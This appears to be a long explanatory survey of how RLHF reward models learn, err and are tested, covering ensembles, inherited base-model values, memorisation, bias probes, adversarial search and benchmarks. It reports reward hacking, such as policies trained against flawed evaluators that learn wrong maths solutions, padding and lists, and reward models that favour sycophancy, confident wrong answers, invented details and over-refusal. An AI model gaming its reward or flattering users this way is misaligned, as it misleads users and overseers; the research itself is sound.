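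Developers can also use disagreement between reward models as a warning. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) trained ten reward models on about 50,000 preference pairs and measured how much their scores for the same answer varied. On each of four sets of test questions, the median variance was above 3.8, or a standard deviation of about 2 points. The gap between the preferred and rejected answers also varied from model to model, so the models' scores differed by more than a constant.

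That study is weaker evidence of different rules than it may appear. The ten models were ten heads on one shared base model. Banerjee and colleagues trained the base model with a single head, froze it, added nine more heads, and trained all ten for half a pass through the data. Some of the variation may be left over from the heads' starting weights. The gaps would also vary if one head's scores were twice another's, even though those two heads would rank every pair identically.

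The variance was still useful. Banerjee and colleagues trained 80 small policies in the ordinary way and 80 with a KL penalty that grew with the variance, so that a policy was penalised more for favouring answers the heads disagreed about. Based on scores from a larger, separate reward model, 29% of the ordinary policies were no better than the starting model, compared with only 5% of those trained with the variance-based penalty. The average score was about the same for both groups.

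### Errors that all the models share

Averaging the scores of several models can't remove a mistake that every model makes. If five models all overrate an answer by 5 points, so does their average. Measuring how much the models disagree doesn't reveal a shared mistake either, so agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) divides each judge's error into a part that all the judges share and a part specific to that judge. The spread between the judges' scores depends only on the specific parts, so it stays the same however large the shared part is.

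Eisenstein and colleagues found several apparent errors of this kind by looking for ways the optimised answers differed sharply from the labelled ones. In the conversation data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers contained a list. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% for three of the five single models and for the ensemble. Optimised summaries became twice as long and copied much longer stretches of the original post. On a third task, the reward models had learned to detect factual inconsistency from labels on single texts instead of preferences. Every policy trained on that task learned to write shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which helps avoid factual mistakes but makes for poor summaries.

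The labels can explain the longer summaries. Preferred summaries were slightly longer than rejected ones, so each model could learn a small bonus for length. Suppose the five models' bonuses range from 0.008 to 0.012 points per word. A summary with 400 extra words would then gain between 3.2 and 4.8 points. The average gain is 4 and the standard deviation is about 0.6, so an ensemble that subtracts the standard deviation from the average still adds 3.4 points for length. Earlier research had found that ensembles' uncertainty estimates are often high near the boundary between two classes but too low far from the training data, and optimisation moves a policy towards outputs far from that data.

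The lists are harder to explain, because they were equally common in preferred and rejected answers. They may have been correlated with something else that judges liked, or the models may have shared a tendency from pretraining on the same web text. Many users might also like more lists, though probably not in half of all replies.

Theorem 3 of *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect of enlarging an ensemble. It assumes that each training run draws a reward model at random from all those the procedure could produce, whose average is r̄. As n grows, the optimal policy, under a KL penalty, for the average of n such models approaches the true reward of the optimal policy for r̄. The difference in true reward shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many models.

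A large enough ensemble leads to the best achievable policy if the errors of the possible models cancel out, because r̄ then equals the true reward. If the models tend to share an error, r̄ contains it, and adding more models only makes the ensemble reproduce it more exactly. The theorem's guarantee is also very weak when the KL penalty is weak. If no score is larger than 1 in absolute value, the constant in the worst-case bound is about 7 when β is 1 but about 5 billion when β is 0.1.

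Developers can combine models that differ more to reduce shared errors, but this doesn't always work. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a language model on school mathematics problems and rewarded it when four evaluators judged its solutions correct. One evaluator was the model itself, and the other three came from different developers. The evaluators answered a question about each solution, without training on shared preference labels. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the evaluators' average score kept rising. The trained model may have learned to write wrong solutions that all four evaluators scored highly, or that some scored highly enough to raise the average.

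### Values inherited from the base model

Reward models built on different companies' language models differ much more in their starting points than the T5 models did. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models based on Meta's Llama with others based on Google's Gemma.

Christian and colleagues used a dictionary in which psychologists had listed words for two broad kinds of value: agency, which concerns a person's own goals ("freedom", "success", "ability"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "family", "friendship"). Building on an earlier method that scores every item in a model's vocabulary, they asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had the reward model score each word as the whole answer. They then ranked the words by score and found the median rank of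 each group.

They applied this to ten leading public reward models with 54 versions of the question. The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. When the question was about the worst thing instead, the difference reversed, which suggests that the scores reflected the meaning of the question and not just how familiar the words were. The effect was medium-sized. On average, the top ten words included 5 communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, and 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for the Llama-based models.

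The same difference existed before any reward training. Christian and colleagues measured how likely the language models themselves were to answer with each of 82 nouns. Llama again ranked agency words higher and Gemma ranked communion words higher, in both the pretrained versions and those trained to follow instructions.

Christian and colleagues also compared the Gemma and Llama families by reversing the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. This gives the reward that would turn one language model into another. Apart from a constant, that reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of the second model's probability to the first's. They weighted each logarithm by the word's average probability under the two models, so that words both models were very unlikely to produce would not dominate. They computed this for all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 model with a Llama 3 model of up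 to 70 billion parameters. In every pairing, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama was higher for "Freedom" than for "Love".

The public reward models also differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using the same preference pairs and settings for both. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap in how the two models ranked agency and communion words was widest at the start. It narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same until the end. The labels pulled the models towards each other, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and the Llama-based one raised its scores for communion words such as "families".

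More labels narrowed the gap further. Christian and colleagues trained on subsets of a second dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 preference pairs, and found that closing the gap between the two models took roughly 100,000 pairs. The choice of dataset made little difference.

Two other results suggest that 100,000 isn't a general threshold. Two public reward models, one based on each family, still showed a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs. However, their developers had used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, which may also have preserved its values. Christian and colleagues also trained reward models based on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. These favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. The gap between them and the models based on the other two families didn't close with 100,000 pairs, and it seemed, if anything,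 to widen during training on the 77,000 pairs.

The experiment is an incomplete test of underdetermination. Christian and colleagues don't report the held-out accuracy of the models they trained, so we can't tell whether the models fitted people's preferences equally well. One-word answers are also unlike most of what people compare in preference datasets. But that is partly why they are useful here, because the base model has more influence on the score where the labels contain little information.

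This difference isn't obviously a fault. The people who supplied the labels probably never considered whether love is greater than freedom, and they would disagree with each other if asked. Neither answer is absurd, and a developer might be happy with a reward model that favours either. Christian and colleagues didn't train policies against these reward models, so they didn't measure how much the difference would affect a chatbot's ordinary replies.

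Some inherited values are probably welcome. For example, if a base model represents an English explanation and its Welsh translation similarly, a reward model built on it is unlikely to reverse its standard in Welsh. Pretraining on human writing may also give a reward model a rough idea of honesty or kindness that it can apply to situations no judge saw.

The drawback is that developers may adopt such values without choosing them. A company that picks a base model for its accuracy also gets that model's leanings, and the preference labels may be too few to change them. If the company starts the policy from the same base model, the KL penalty won't counteract them either, because it keeps the policy close to a model that has them.

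### Crude rules with memorised exceptions

A reward model can reproduce its labels without learning any rule that explains them all. Suppose the longer answer won in 80 of 100 training pairs. A network could fit every label if it scored answers by length and added a memorised bonus to each of the 20 shorter answers that won. It would be right on about 80% of new pairs from the same source, which is better than most of the real reward models in this section, but it would be wrong on every new pair where the shorter answer was better.

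Gradient descent can easily produce something like this, because the exceptions soon have the largest losses.

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models depend on having seen a particular pair. If a person preferred answer A to answer B, the counterfactual memorisation of that pair is

CM = E[P(A preferred to B), pair in the training data] − E[P(A preferred to B), pair held out].

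P is the probability that the reward model assigns to the person's choice, and E is the average over several trained models. If this probability averages 95% for models trained on the pair and 30% for models trained without it, the pair's CM is 0.65. The other labels alone lead models to the opposite choice, so the models trained on this pair must have learned it as an exception. A pair that models get right with or without training on it has a CM near zero.

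To estimate these averages, Verhoeven and colleagues drew 25 random subsets each from PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community Alignment (about 137,000 pairs in the version they used), and trained a reward model based on Llama 3.2 1B on each subset. Every pair was in 20 of its dataset's subsets and missing from the other 5, and each person's labels were included or left out together. A smaller set of experiments on PRISM with a 3-billion-parameter model gave very similar results.

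The researchers deliberately trained the reward models for longer than developers normally would. Accuracy at predicting held-out choices was highest after one pass through the data, at 65% on PRISM and 72% on Community Alignment. After three passes, the models fit the training labels more closely, as measured by training loss, but their held-out accuracy had fallen slightly, to 63% and 69%.

Most pairs needed little memorisation. To see what the others had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues trained a second network to predict CM from 84 features of the answers and from information about the people and language models involved. It explained 39% of the variation in CM on PRISM and about a third on Community Alignment. These are associations, so they don't show which features the reward models used internally.

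PRISM users rated each answer from 1 to 100, and the reward models fitted a training pair much better if its two ratings were far apart. On held-out pairs, the difference in ratings hardly mattered except at the extremes. This is surprising, because one would hope that the models learn a general rule that covers the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. The training method may be partly responsible for the PRISM result, because the loss included the difference in ratings. But the researchers found the same pattern on Community Alignment, where they estimated how clear each preference was and did not use the estimates in training.

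On PRISM, the strongest predictor of memorisation was which language model wrote the answer. The reward models never saw the names of the 21 language models, but they consistently scored some models' writing higher than others', in nearly the same order as people did. They then memorised many cases in which an answer from a usually worse model won. Favouring the writing of better models is a reasonable way to guess the winner in PRISM, since those models write better answers on average. It becomes a spurious rule when a weak model writes a good answer, and it could reward a policy for copying a strong model's style.

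In Community Alignment, one language model wrote all the answers, so the reward models couldn't use this shortcut. They did much worse on held-out pairs from people who had at most finished secondary school, and had to memorise these people's choices. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second round of recruitment, meant to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or in the topics they discussed, and conclude that the models had memorised a trait of how the dataset was made. These people may instead have liked different answers. Because nearly all of them joined in the same round, the data can't separate the two explanations.

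The reward models also behaved much like the word counter with exceptions. On held-out pairs, they favoured answers that were longer, more complex and did what the user asked. These features mattered less on training pairs, because the models had learned which pairs were exceptions. On PRISM, the pairs that needed the most memorisation included many in which a person had preferred a very short answer, sometimes a single word. The models also had to memorise people's preferences for refusals. As a result, a reward model could favour a compliant answer to a new dangerous request, which is the reverse of what happened with the harmlessness model that rewarded refusing to discuss yogurt.

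Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on data from language models or groups of users that did not contribute to the training data, so that shortcuts like these do not inflate accuracy figures.

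## Behavioural tests of finished reward models

Most people who use a reward model have one finished network, often downloaded from another organisation, and cannot retrain it. They can still learn a lot about its implied rule from how it scores text. They can score every possible short answer, change one feature of an answer while keeping its quality the same, or search for answers that the model misjudges.

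### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and Gemma 2 has about 256,000, few enough for a reward model to score every token as a one-token answer to a question. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten public reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on the RewardBench leaderboard. Their main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

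These are some of the highest and lowest answers for two of the models, which came from the same developer:

| | Gemma-based model | Llama-based model |
|---|---|---|
| Highest | "LOVE" (4.56), "felicity", "sonder", "wonder", "hope" | "freedom" (3.36), "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION", "imagination" |
| Lowest | "raping" (−9.63), "Hitler", "murderers", several slurs | ".assertFalse" (−11.43), "homosexuals" (−11.31), "jihadists", other pieces of code |

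("Sonder" is a word that a writer coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.)

Some of the models' rankings are absurd. The Llama-based model gave "homosexuals" the second-lowest score in its vocabulary, below "raping" at −10.68. The Gemma-based model put "pathologist" among its 22 worst answers, alongside "killers" and "massacres". Other rankings are easier to defend. Putting a fragment of code last is reasonable, and whether love or freedom comes first is a matter of taste, so a model that favours either is at most biased. The base model accounts for some of the difference in which one a model favours, as Christian and colleagues later confirmed by training Llama and Gemma reward models on identical labels.

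Christian and colleagues compared the models with people using data from EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things they rank higher. The data included about 1.8 million choices from 12,515 users, covering some 7,500 things, people and concepts. The reward models scored each item as an answer to "What one single thing, person, or concept is the greatest ever?" On average, two models put about 78% of pairs in the same order, while a model and the human ranking agreed on only about 65%. These percentages are converted from average Kendall correlations of 0.55 and 0.29, ignoring ties. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, and another ranked "Sports bra" first.

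People ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. People may have read the question differently from the models, perhaps thinking about importance or size as they clicked through pairs on a website. The gap for "Black people" is more worrying, since people ranked it about 203rd and the models about 6,591st. Christian and colleagues suspect that minority groups appear in the training data mostly in offensive answers that judges rejected, so the models learned to penalize any mention of those groups. Such a rule would be spurious but would fit every label of that kind. This explanation remains a guess because the developers documented their training data poorly. Visitors to the website also aren't a representative sample, and any ethnic group is a strange answer to the question. Comparing the scores of several groups, including majorities, would be a fairer test of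 prejudice.

The researchers also had the models score tokens as answers to questions asking for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. The models did not simply reverse their rankings between the two questions. Many tokens scored badly on both, which is sensible for pieces of code. Some scored well on both, including "depends", a reasonable way to avoid answering, but also "sonder", which makes little sense as a reply to either question.

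Under the positive questions, scores usually distinguished good words from very good ones more sharply than bad words from very bad ones. Under the "worst" question the pattern reversed on average, though only five of the ten models showed the reversal. Christian and colleagues note that developers ask judges which answer is better, never which is worse, and suggest that this makes reward models insensitive to differences between bad outputs. Consistent with this, the models agreed with people less about the bottom 100 items on EloEverything than about the top 100. But the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly, because it changed the question put to the reward models, not the one put to judges.

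Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. The effect was significant in all ten models for "best", eight for "greatest" and seven for "worst". Pleasant words are more common in English, which could explain some of this. After adjusting for how positive each word was, the effect was significant in two, five and eight models respectively. So there is good evidence of a preference for familiar words under the negative question, but much less under the positive ones. The bias is mild, and a familiar word is often the clearer answer.

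Reward models don't usually score one-word answers, and a policy would hardly ever reply "homosexuals" to this question. The practical concern is whether the reward model gives a lower score to an ordinary, helpful paragraph for mentioning gay people. A list of tokens can suggest which paragraphs to test, but it can't show whether this happens.

Longer answers are too numerous to score exhaustively, so Christian and colleagues used the network's gradients to find token swaps likely to raise the score, and repeated the process. For the Gemma-based model, "\*\* LOVE \*\*" scored 9.05, about twice as much as "LOVE" alone. (Double asterisks commonly mark bold text.) One of the highest-scoring answers to "What is the worst thing ever?" began "PHD HERE" and ended "This famous response WINS!" It scored 7.52 without naming anything bad. The absurdity therefore extends beyond single words, though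 these strings are ungrammatical and a KL penalty would strongly discourage a policy from writing them.

### Changing one feature at a time

In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) tested whether features such as bold text, lists and emojis raise the score by themselves. They took normal answers that contained one of these features and removed only that feature. They made 200 pairs for each feature and recorded how often a model preferred the original.

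A reward model called FsfairX preferred the bold version 95.5% of the time, the version with a list 68.5% and the version with emojis only 15%. Its developers' training data showed similar preferences. Other researchers had already produced a corrected version using data designed to remove several known biases. The correction reduced the preference for bold to 77.5%, but the preference for lists rose to 84%.

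Zhang and colleagues treat a 50% win rate as the unbiased result. That is too strict, because a list can make instructions easier to follow. The win rate also shows only the direction of a bias, not its size. A bonus of 0.01 points for bold text would decide every comparison between otherwise identical answers, but it would almost never make a bad answer beat a good one.

In a training experiment, the researchers removed every example containing lists from a dataset of comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. It preferred lists in 51% of test pairs. When they added pairs in which the answer with a list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. For bold text, the same proportion raised it from 57.5% to 88%. A few hundred labels were enough to produce these increases because the rest of the data contained no examples of the feature that could counteract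 them.

One way to test whether a bias matters is to make it compete with correctness. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models this way. Three were from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the one then leading the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Another was from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), and the last was an older model based on DeBERTa, a smaller kind of language model.

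For the length test, Llama 3.1 8B generated 100 solutions to each of a set of school mathematics problems. For each problem, the researchers picked one correct and one incorrect solution, which averaged 171 and 184 words respectively. They had Llama pad the correct solution to an average of 477 words without changing the answer. A reward model that rewards only correctness should score the correct solution above the incorrect one equally often whether or not it is padded.

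The uncertainty test compared confident answers ("The answer is…") with hedged ones ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…") on four question sets covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Fein and colleagues accept that a reward model should score a confident correct answer above a hedged correct one. They only require that it score both above any wrong answer, and a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong one.

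The test for sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, used only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest. It then added the user's suggestion, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, to the prompt and checked whether the model now favoured that suggestion.

| Reward model | Concise correct beats incorrect | Padded correct beats incorrect | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Favours the user's wrong suggestion | Favours the user's right suggestion |
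|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% | 60.2% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% | 95.9% |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% | 89.3% |

The DeBERTa model couldn't tell correct solutions from incorrect ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded, so it behaved almost like the word counter. The four newer models preferred the wrong solution more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues think the developers overcorrected.

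The newer models don't penalise length everywhere, though. On the varied answers in RewardBench 2, their scores rose with length, with correlations between 0.27 and 0.47, perhaps because the longer answers there may be better. In the mathematics test, they penalised padding enough to sometimes score a wrong solution above a padded correct one, but neither "shorter is better" nor "longer is better" describes their general rule well.

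Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. On the mathematics questions, the Skywork model based on Llama preferred the hedged correct answer to a confident wrong one only 26.5% of the time. When both answers were wrong, it preferred the hedged one 0.7% of the time. Optimising a policy against this model would strongly reward sounding sure, whether or not the policy was right. The result depends on one clumsy hedging sentence, and a more natural expression of doubt might lower accuracy less.

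All five models often switched to the user's wrong answer. The researchers had selected questions that every model answered correctly without a suggestion. With a correct suggestion (last column of the table), DeBERTa was right only 60% of the time. Changing the prompt at all evidently disrupts that model's scores, so its 63% agreement with wrong suggestions is poor evidence of sycophancy. The AllenAI model gives much stronger evidence, because it was right 99.6% of the time with a correct suggestion but switched to the wrong answer 58% of the time with a wrong one.

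Fein and colleagues also moved the correct option between positions in a list of four choices. The effect on accuracy depended heavily on the reward model and the subject. For DeBERTa on mathematics, accuracy varied between positions with a standard deviation of 27.7 points, mostly because the model favoured the last option. For the Llama-based Skywork model on general knowledge questions, the standard deviation was only 0.8 points.

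The fifth test checked whether the reward models preferred particular language models' writing. For each of 4,800 answers, the researchers calculated how likely each of ten language models was to write it, compared with the other nine, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged only about 0.1 in size, though every reward model had some between 0.2 and 0.4. This test provides weaker evidence than the others because it did not control for quality, so an answer that resembles a good model's writing may score well because it is good.

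### Removing a direction inside the network

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these biases without retraining. They worked on h, the list of numbers from which the head computes the score. To find how a reward model represents hedging, they averaged h over many hedged answers, averaged it over the same answers without the hedge, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p. They replaced h with

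h − α(p · h)p,

where p · h measures how far h extends along p, and α sets how much of that to remove. With α = 1, nothing along p is left. This is called null-space projection. To remove several directions, they first made them perpendicular to one another, then subtracted the corresponding term for each.

Suppose a network represented each answer with only two numbers, verbosity and correctness, and its head computed 2 × correctness − verbosity. A padded correct answer with verbosity 3 and correctness 4 would score 5, while a concise wrong answer with verbosity 1 and correctness 3.5 would score 6. Removing the verbosity direction sets verbosity to zero for both, so the scores become 8 and 7 and the correct answer scores higher. In a real network, the direction found for verbosity may also carry some information about correctness, and projecting it out removes that information too.

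The method worked best on hedging. Hedging the correct answer had lowered accuracy by 9 to 31 points, depending on the model. Afterwards the loss was less than 2 points in every model, and in two of them hedging slightly raised accuracy. On the length test, the AllenAI model's accuracy with padded correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, while its accuracy with concise ones hardly changed. DeBERTa's accuracy with padded correct solutions fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, because without its preference for length it did no better than chance. The Skywork model based on Llama didn't improve significantly. Position bias shrank in some models but didn't disappear.

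The projection did not correct sycophancy, because whenever it made the models agree less with wrong suggestions, it also made them agree less with right ones or caused other problems. Fein and colleagues conclude that the network represents agreement along much the same direction as useful information. They also expect that a single direction won't be enough to capture the preference for particular models' styles, because that preference is mixed up with content in ways that vary between prompts.

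Removing a direction can also make a reward model worse. When the researchers attached "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to answers, an ideal reward model would have favoured high confidence only on correct ones. Full projection raised the correlation between favoured confidence and correctness from 0.18 to 0.39 in one Skywork model, but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in another, whose preference for confidence had been partly justified. Removing the length, position and hedging directions together reduced average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) warns that correcting one bias at a time can redirect optimisation towards another.

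### Searching for mistakes

All the tests so far began with a person suspecting a bias. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) instead had a language model look at answers and their scores and propose features that seemed to earn a high reward. Other language models rewrote answers with and without each feature, changing as little else as possible. The program kept features that raised the reward but made the answer worse according to Claude Sonnet 4.5, then proposed variations on them and repeated the process.

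They applied this to the same leading Skywork model, with prompts on twenty topics. Of the 17 candidate biases that reached the final test, 10 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. The strangest was that the model gave higher scores to answers about politics when they had three spaces between words, though it didn't do this on every topic. Few people would have thought to test for this. The search started with typing errors, which lowered the scores, then moved to repeated words, which lowered them more, and then to extra spaces, which raised them.

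The reward model showed a more harmful preference when users asked about plausible events that had never happened. Adding invented details to the answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average, enough for the Bradley–Terry formula to predict that people would prefer it 93% of the time. The judge preferred the invented version in only 16% of comparisons. The judge is also a language model, so it could share some of the reward model's mistakes, and the search would then discard them. But the invented details are false whatever the judge prefers, because the events never happened.

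*Reward Models Can Improve Themselves* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) describes REFORM, a method that searches for individual misjudged answers instead of features. Given a labelled pair of a good and a bad answer, it looks for a new version of either one that still deserves its label but leads the reward model to score the bad answer above the good one.

To produce a good answer with a low score, the program starts with a policy trained to give good answers. At each step the policy proposes its most likely next tokens, and the program chooses among them mainly for low reward, with an adjustment to keep the text fluent. To produce a bad answer with a high score, it uses a policy trained on reversed labels and chooses tokens that raise the reward. The policy is meant to keep the answer good or bad while the choice of tokens pushes the reward model's score in the wrong direction. Reward models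 normally score only complete answers, so their scores for partial ones are a rough guide.

Pathmanathan and Huang tested *REFORM* on reward models built from Mistral 7B, using two datasets about helpfulness and harm. They had Gemini, Google's language model, check that the answers were in fact good or bad. REFORM was better at finding good answers with low scores than random changes or rewrites based on a list of known features, but only about as good as those simpler methods at finding bad answers with high scores. The reward models were only 63% and 69% accurate on ordinary test pairs, so finding mistakes in a better one might be harder. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026), they extended the tests to a larger Qwen model and reported that retraining on the failures made reward models more robust.

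*REFORM* finds examples of mistakes but not the reasons for them, so a person still has to work out what, if anything, the misjudged answers have in common. Pathmanathan and Huang say that it can't find every failure. The search only covers tokens that its policies are likely to generate, and an RLHF policy that has moved far from its starting point might generate others.

### What a passed test excludes

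A reward model that passes one of these tests can't be following any rule that would have made it fail. This is useful, but it covers only the rules that a person or search program tested, and only over the range tested. A model that treats 171-word and 477-word solutions equally could still favour 5,000-word solutions. Testing one hedging sentence provides little evidence about how the model treats the thousands of other ways to express doubt.

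A behavioural test's result applies only to the subjects and features it covers. Wang and colleagues found that the Skywork model had no preference for lists across a broad mix of prompts, but a strong one on requests for how-to guides. The broad test alone would have missed this bias because the how-to prompts had too little influence on the average. Methods for removing biases have the same limit. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for instance, covers length, paragraphs, overlap with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text, and acknowledges that its method may not work on anything else.

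Random testing avoids the need to guess which faults to look for, but it can easily miss a rare fault that optimisation will find, such as a bizarre answer that a policy at first writes once in a million tries. A search guided by the reward model's own scores is a better test because it explores the same answers that an optimised policy will.

A failed test is easier to interpret than a passed one, provided the change left quality the same. If a reward model clearly scores a wrong answer above a right one even once, the rule implied by its scores differs from the intended one. It takes further evidence to show that the fault is common or large enough to affect a policy.

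### Benchmarks as independent checks

Developers usually choose a reward model by its score on a benchmark, a public set of test questions. The best known is *RewardBench* (2024). It had little human preference data, and its developers admitted that they didn't know how well its results predicted success in training. They also warned that some models might have trained on its questions. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) reports that, later that year, the benchmark's developers told the Skywork team that about 5,000 prompts in the team's training data might overlap with the test. The team's scores went up after it removed those prompts and retrained, so the overlap hadn't inflated them, but the benchmark and the training labels had not been fully separate.

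*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of which are previously unreleased questions that real users asked chatbots. A reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four, so guessing gives 25%. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original *RewardBench*.

How independent this check is varies by section. In the section on precise instructions, such as answering without the letter u, a program checks most of what matters. Confident or well-formatted prose does not affect the program's result, so this is about as independent as a check can be. The top Skywork model scored 66.3% here, its lowest result in any section. For factual accuracy, two language models decide which answers are correct, and they may share errors with reward models that learned from similar text or similar judges. Another section uses questions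 with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". It tests whether the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers is larger than the differences among the right ones, which ordinary accuracy does not measure.

A benchmark can also contain the same coincidences as the training labels. *UNMASK* (2026) searched the answers in RewardBench 2 for superficial features that predict which one is correct. In the safety section, apologetic refusals predicted the correct answer extremely well, as expected when each question has one answer that declines and three that comply. A reward model that scored every refusal highly, like the one that approved of refusing to discuss yogurt, would do very well in this section. In the section on factual accuracy, Markdown headings helped predict the correct answer.

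Benchmarks can be designed to avoid such coincidences. RM-Bench includes hard cases meant to prevent a model from relying on style, and according to *SteerRM* (2026), many reward models do little better than chance on them. This result is much more informative than a high score on pairs where the correct answer also looks better.

The Skywork model that came first on RewardBench 2, with 84.1%, still preferred triple spaces, invented details and confident wrong answers. The benchmark's ranking also doesn't reliably identify the best reward model for training. Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predicted best-of-n results well but were a less complete guide to reinforcement learning, where even a high-scoring reward model could do much worse if its base model came from a different family than the policy. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow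 individual users' preferences, found that its own ranking of reward models correlated only weakly with their usefulness, with rank correlations of 0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for reinforcement learning. The correlations for two older personalised benchmarks were 0.14 or lower.

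## Methods for stating what a reward model has learned

Behavioural tests show a reward model's individual verdicts, from which developers must infer its rule. If developers could write the rule down, they could judge it directly and reject some rules without further testing, such as "prefer the answer that agrees with whatever the user assumed". Some researchers search for a written rubric that reproduces the reward model's choices, while others look inside the network for identifiable features that raise or lower the score.

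### Rubrics that imitate a reward model

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents OpenAI's method, ARGO (Automated Rubric Grader Optimization). It searches for a rubric, a written list of grading criteria, that leads a language model to judge pairs of answers as the reward model does. ARGO changes only the rubric in the language model's prompt, not the model itself.

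In each round, a second language model writes many candidate rubrics. The judge applies each one to pairs of answers, and the program measures how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's. Reinforcement learning then trains the second model to produce rubrics like those that matched most closely. Finally, the program reviews the round's attempts and rewrites the second model's instructions based on what worked and what didn't.

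The search looks for the rubric that minimises

average of KL(P(A preferred to B) under the reward model, P(A preferred to B) under the judge with the rubric),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the average covers all the prompts and pairs. If the reward model gives A an 80% chance of being preferred and the judge gives it 60%, the divergence is about 0.09. If the judge gives A only 30%, it is about 0.53. A good rubric therefore has to match the reward model's confidence as well as its choice of winner.

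Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to reward models trained on the preferences of two groups. Population A resembled ordinary ChatGPT users, and Population B consisted of experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. One of the best rubrics for Population A lists relevance first, followed by concrete deliverables such as code, lists and names, which are "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies", and puts accuracy fourth. According to the same rubric, the reward model seems to score answers higher when they accept the user's premise and confirm their view in a confident tone, and it may penalise a refusal to guess. Sodhi and colleagues warn that optimising for these preferences could produce flattery like GPT-4o's.

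The rubric for Population B rewards giving exactly what the user asked for, with few extras, and keeping refusals under 60 words. It penalises invented details and false claims to have done something, such as sending an email. The two groups also saw different prompts and answers, so taste alone doesn't explain the difference between the rubrics.

Another reward model was trained on people's aesthetic comparisons of web pages with the same content but different designs. Its rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In one example, the reward model preferred the better-looking page even though its buttons were broken. The reward model may have learned exactly what its judges cared about, since they were comparing appearances, but its rule would still be wrong for training a model to build websites for people to use.

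On Population A, rubrics trained to match the reward model were about 76% accurate, compared with about 64% for rubrics trained on the users' own choices. Sodhi and colleagues think the reward model smooths out noise in those choices, which makes its preferences easier to describe. That is plausible, but in their main results "accuracy" means agreement with the reward model. If it means the same here, the rubrics trained to match the reward model had an obvious advantage.

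### Different rubrics that fit equally well

Different rubrics can agree equally well with a reward model, just as different reward models can agree equally well with the same labels. Two rubrics that each match the reward model on 76% of pairs could disagree with each other on as many as 48%. The pairs a rubric fails to match may be mostly noise and close calls, but some could also result from an odd rule. The leading Skywork model, for example, scored answers about politics higher when they had three spaces between words. If such answers appeared in one pair out of 500, a rubric that ignored the spaces would lose at most 0.2 percentage points of agreement, so choosing rubrics by agreement would do little to favor one that mentioned them.

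Very different descriptions of the same preferences can fit almost equally well. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) set the task of finding a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many recorded preferences as possible. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) produced such lists for the PRISM dataset using DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini. DeepSeek's list reproduced 65.7% of held-out choices and GPT-4o mini's reproduced 66.0%. DeepSeek's principles included expressing understanding of the user's concern and fully embodying a character's traits. GPT-4o mini's included inviting the user to say more, giving practical advice about cash flow, and not mentioning earlier failures with a recipe.

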